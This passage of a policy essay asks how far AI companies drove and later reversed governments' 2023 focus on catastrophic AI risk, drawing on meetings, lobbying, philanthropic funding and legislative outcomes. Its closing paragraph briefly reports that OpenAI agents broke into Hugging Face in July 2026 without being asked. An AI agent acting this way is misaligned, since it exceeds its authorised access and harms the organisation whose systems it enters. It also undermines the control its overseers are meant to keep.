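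The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google went to the White House on 4 May. Biden dropped in and told them he hoped they could "educate us" about what society needed, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The White House's official account (2023) lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction.

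On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three executives and Hinton signed it.

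In June Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. He also put more focus on safety in a new £100 million taskforce that the government had set up largely to build British AI capability. The taskforce's new head was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that by October Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

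American officials had therefore made AI a priority a month before they met the executives, and were worried about a wide range of harms. Britain took up the language of existential threats within eight weeks of its white paper, in a joint statement with three developers. If the industry caused the turn anywhere, it most likely did so in Britain.

Even there, accounts differ on who raised the subject. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who recalled that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed the extinction declaration. But the declaration was not yet public, so either Sunak knew of it early or the sources confused two conversations. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead a summit.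 Both accounts may be right. A House of Lords committee had already suggested a London summit on AI ethics in 2018.

### Credibility and access

The best evidence of industry influence concerns the credibility that executives gave to warnings about extreme risks. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about these risks, and gave this as a reason for Britain to lead on safety. His phrase includes Hinton as well as the executives. But if only academics had signed the declaration, ministers would naturally have asked the companies whether it was true, and a confident denial might have persuaded them to drop the issue. The executives removed this most obvious objection by signing.

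Prestige can also lend weight to people who dismiss the danger. Status came up as a channel of industry influence in seven of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. One expert spoke of politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described executives who tell officials that the people who build AI understand it and are not afraid of it. In 2023, Altman was warning of the danger while some of the industry's other best-known figures, including Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, were dismissing it, so officials still had to decide whom to believe.

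Access to leaders explains less of the 2023 turn. Altman and Amodei attended both the White House and the Downing Street meetings, yet the two governments recorded different risks afterwards. Other groups also had access. Biden met AI experts and academics in San Francisco in June to hear views from outside the industry. Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil* (2023).

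Some British ties were less visible. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the summit, had taken leave from Entrepreneur First, an investment company he co-founded. Two of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in it, according to *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) by the campaign group The Citizens. These ties are a good reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but they don't show that the investors influenced any particular decision.

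### Policy text and voluntary commitments

The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ computing operations, is the figure Anthropic had suggested that June. The match may be a coincidence. Officials wanted a threshold above every existing model, and only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵, so the next power of ten was an obvious choice.

The word "frontier" is stronger evidence. Company staff helped write the July paper that defined frontier AI regulation, four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Britain renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The term directed attention to a few very large models and away from the many smaller systems that employers and police forces already used. Markus Anderljung, who led the July paper, also co-wrote the history by Ritchie and colleagues, which treats the idea as useful but notes critics' fear that it would centralise power.

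Much of Biden's executive order on AI came from outside the industry. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden made labels and watermarks a priority because he had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing, and the order covers privacy, civil rights and workers. It does not include a licensing requirement, the most far-reaching measure that any developer had proposed.

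The White House did much to bring about the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Reed and Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, worked to persuade companies to sign public pledges, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). But a pledge needs the company's consent, so the company can veto any term it dislikes.

The developers had promised Sunak "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. The British government asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, because handing them to one government would invite the same demand from others and increase the risk of theft. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it, TIME reports. They did win a promise that the companies would not log the government's tests, because the logs would have let a developer see what the testers were looking for. The industry probably had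 more influence over what governments could do about catastrophic risk than over whether they decided to address it.

### ChatGPT, scientists and officials

OpenAI helped cause the turn by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, which explains the timing better than lobbying does. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had left the White House the previous summer, told Diamond that the chatbot served to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt.

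Warnings alone had achieved little before 2023. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced fears about AI by 2015. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane".

ChatGPT's release doesn't fully explain why governments focused on catastrophic risk, since the chatbot's visible faults were false answers and help with cheating. That concern came from scientists and executives. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) linked the tougher British tone to both the panic about ChatGPT and scientists' apocalyptic warnings. Hinton had worked for Google, but he gave up his job to speak, so it is hard to describe him as the company's spokesman.

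Politicians also had their own reasons. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and wanted to avoid repeating the mistake. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president more to worry about. Sunak wanted a role for Britain after Brexit, and the effort he put into Bletchley suggested a prime minister with "one eye on his legacy", according to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*.

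### Advisers paid by philanthropists

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had spent years drawing attention to catastrophic risk. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that it was paying the salaries, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing, had one who came straight from OpenAI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that new think tanks with similar backing were also opening in the city.

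Critics told Politico that the network would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, and that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board.

Open Philanthropy replied that its grant to OpenAI had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also argued that rules for frontier models would burden only the richest developers. Horizon denied choosing fellows for their views on long-term risk or sending them to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also welcomed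 a range of opinions.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, objected that Politico's reporter treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". The commenter had a point, because industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. But paying the salary of someone who works in a senator's office gives a donor access that most lobbyists lack, and voters should be able to find out about it easily.

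The network probably affected the content of the debate more than its timing. Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to one Georgetown University think tank by 2019, four years before the turn. Congress had few technical experts of its own when it suddenly wanted advice, and the network could supply them. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, another think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, emailed a licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a separate set of policy groups established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He claimed to have shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. Altman made his proposal to the Senate on 16 May, so some congressional staff had probably already heard about licensing from someone other than a developer.

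The network did not simply act on behalf of the companies it had ties to. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while several of the experts Open Philanthropy funded were recommending it. Politico's headline also exaggerates the experts' success, since Congress never passed a licensing law.

### Who moved first in the retreat

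Governments mostly dropped their focus on catastrophic risk before developers stopped endorsing it, which suggests that the developers' shift did not cause the governments'. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order in July 2024, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain had moved by 13 February, as reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI and Google did not send the White House their requests for preemption until March. They seem to have followed the politics in what they asked of Washington, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in California before the election.

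Technology investors may well have led the retreat. Andreessen had campaigned against AI regulation since June 2023, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI. Investors who had never endorsed the 2023 turn gained influence in 2025, and the developers who had endorsed it adjusted their positions. The industry therefore shares responsibility for the retreat, but this does not mean it created the concern behind the 2023 turn.

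Governments also stayed more involved in the subject than the argument implies. The federal testing institute survived under a new name, and three states enacted frontier safety laws in 2025 and 2026. State legislators grew more interested in catastrophic risk while most developers were losing enthusiasm for binding rules.

### Where developers won and lost

The developers' record since 2023 gives some idea of how much they could have achieved that year.

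| Episode | What developers and their allies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft asked for it | Congress did not create a licence |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought it probably worth having | Newsom vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | A trade group lobbied for it on behalf of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate struck it by 99 to 1 |
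| SB 53, September 2025 | Trade groups opposed it; Anthropic endorsed it | Newsom signed it |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | Investors and OpenAI's president funded candidates who favoured preemption; Anthropic funded a rival group | In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost |
| Federal safety law, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory rules | Senate talks stalled, and Congress had passed nothing by early December |

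The companies succeeded most clearly when they needed only one governor to veto a bill, although Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. They failed whenever they needed Congress to pass a law, whether to require licences, ban state laws or set national safety rules. The midterms are weaker evidence, because Democrats did well for many reasons unrelated to AI.

This pattern fits what governments did in 2023. They held a summit, set up two testing institutes, issued an executive order and secured a set of pledges. None of these needed new legislation, and all except the order depended partly on the companies' cooperation. Developers' support could make such measures much easier, but it had not been enough to produce a statute by December 2026.

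### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU adopted binding rules despite industry resistance. Its AI Act originally regulated the uses of AI. In 2023 European legislators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and further duties for those whose models posed "systemic risk". The Act initially presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations posed such a risk. The law passed in March 2024.

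Companies had many chances to object to the rules. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Companies tried to raise the computing threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. The French developer Mistral sought an exemption with help from its co-founder Cédric O, a former government minister. The companies won some changes, as OpenAI had earlier when legislators declined to treat every general-purpose system as high-risk, but they did not stop the rules.

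The EU's experience shows that a government can regulate the most capable models without the industry's support. It is less useful for judging whether the industry's warnings mattered, because EU officials had heard the same warnings as British and American officials. The EU also had less to lose, since most of the affected developers were American and European politicians could impose costs on them with less worry about jobs at home.

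### What the reversal can prove

The developers helped bring about the 2023 turn. Their warnings made it respectable, the terms they used narrowed its focus, and the new testing institutes were limited by their need for the developers' consent. But ChatGPT, independent scientists and officials' own worries were already pushing governments towards AI regulation, so some version of the turn would quite likely have happened without the executives. It might have started later and focused more on bias, jobs and fraud.

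A company's later opposition to regulation does not prove that it was insincere before. People can believe in a danger and still dislike a particular bill, lose an argument with their colleagues, or give way to a hostile government. But the retreat should matter to anyone who took the danger seriously mainly because executives did. If Altman's 2023 testimony was a reason to worry, his 2025 testimony was a reason to worry somewhat less, and OpenAI's September 2026 statement was a reason to worry more again. All of this evidence is weak because the speakers have so much at stake.

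Proof of insincerity would not settle whether the risk is real either. That depends on the reasons for expecting it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI systems would seek power over people, and holds that governments' unprecedented concern about existential risk needs a correspondingly strong case. If that criticism succeeds, the concern was excessive even if every executive was sincere. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe, but it is better evidence about loss of control than anything a company has told a government.
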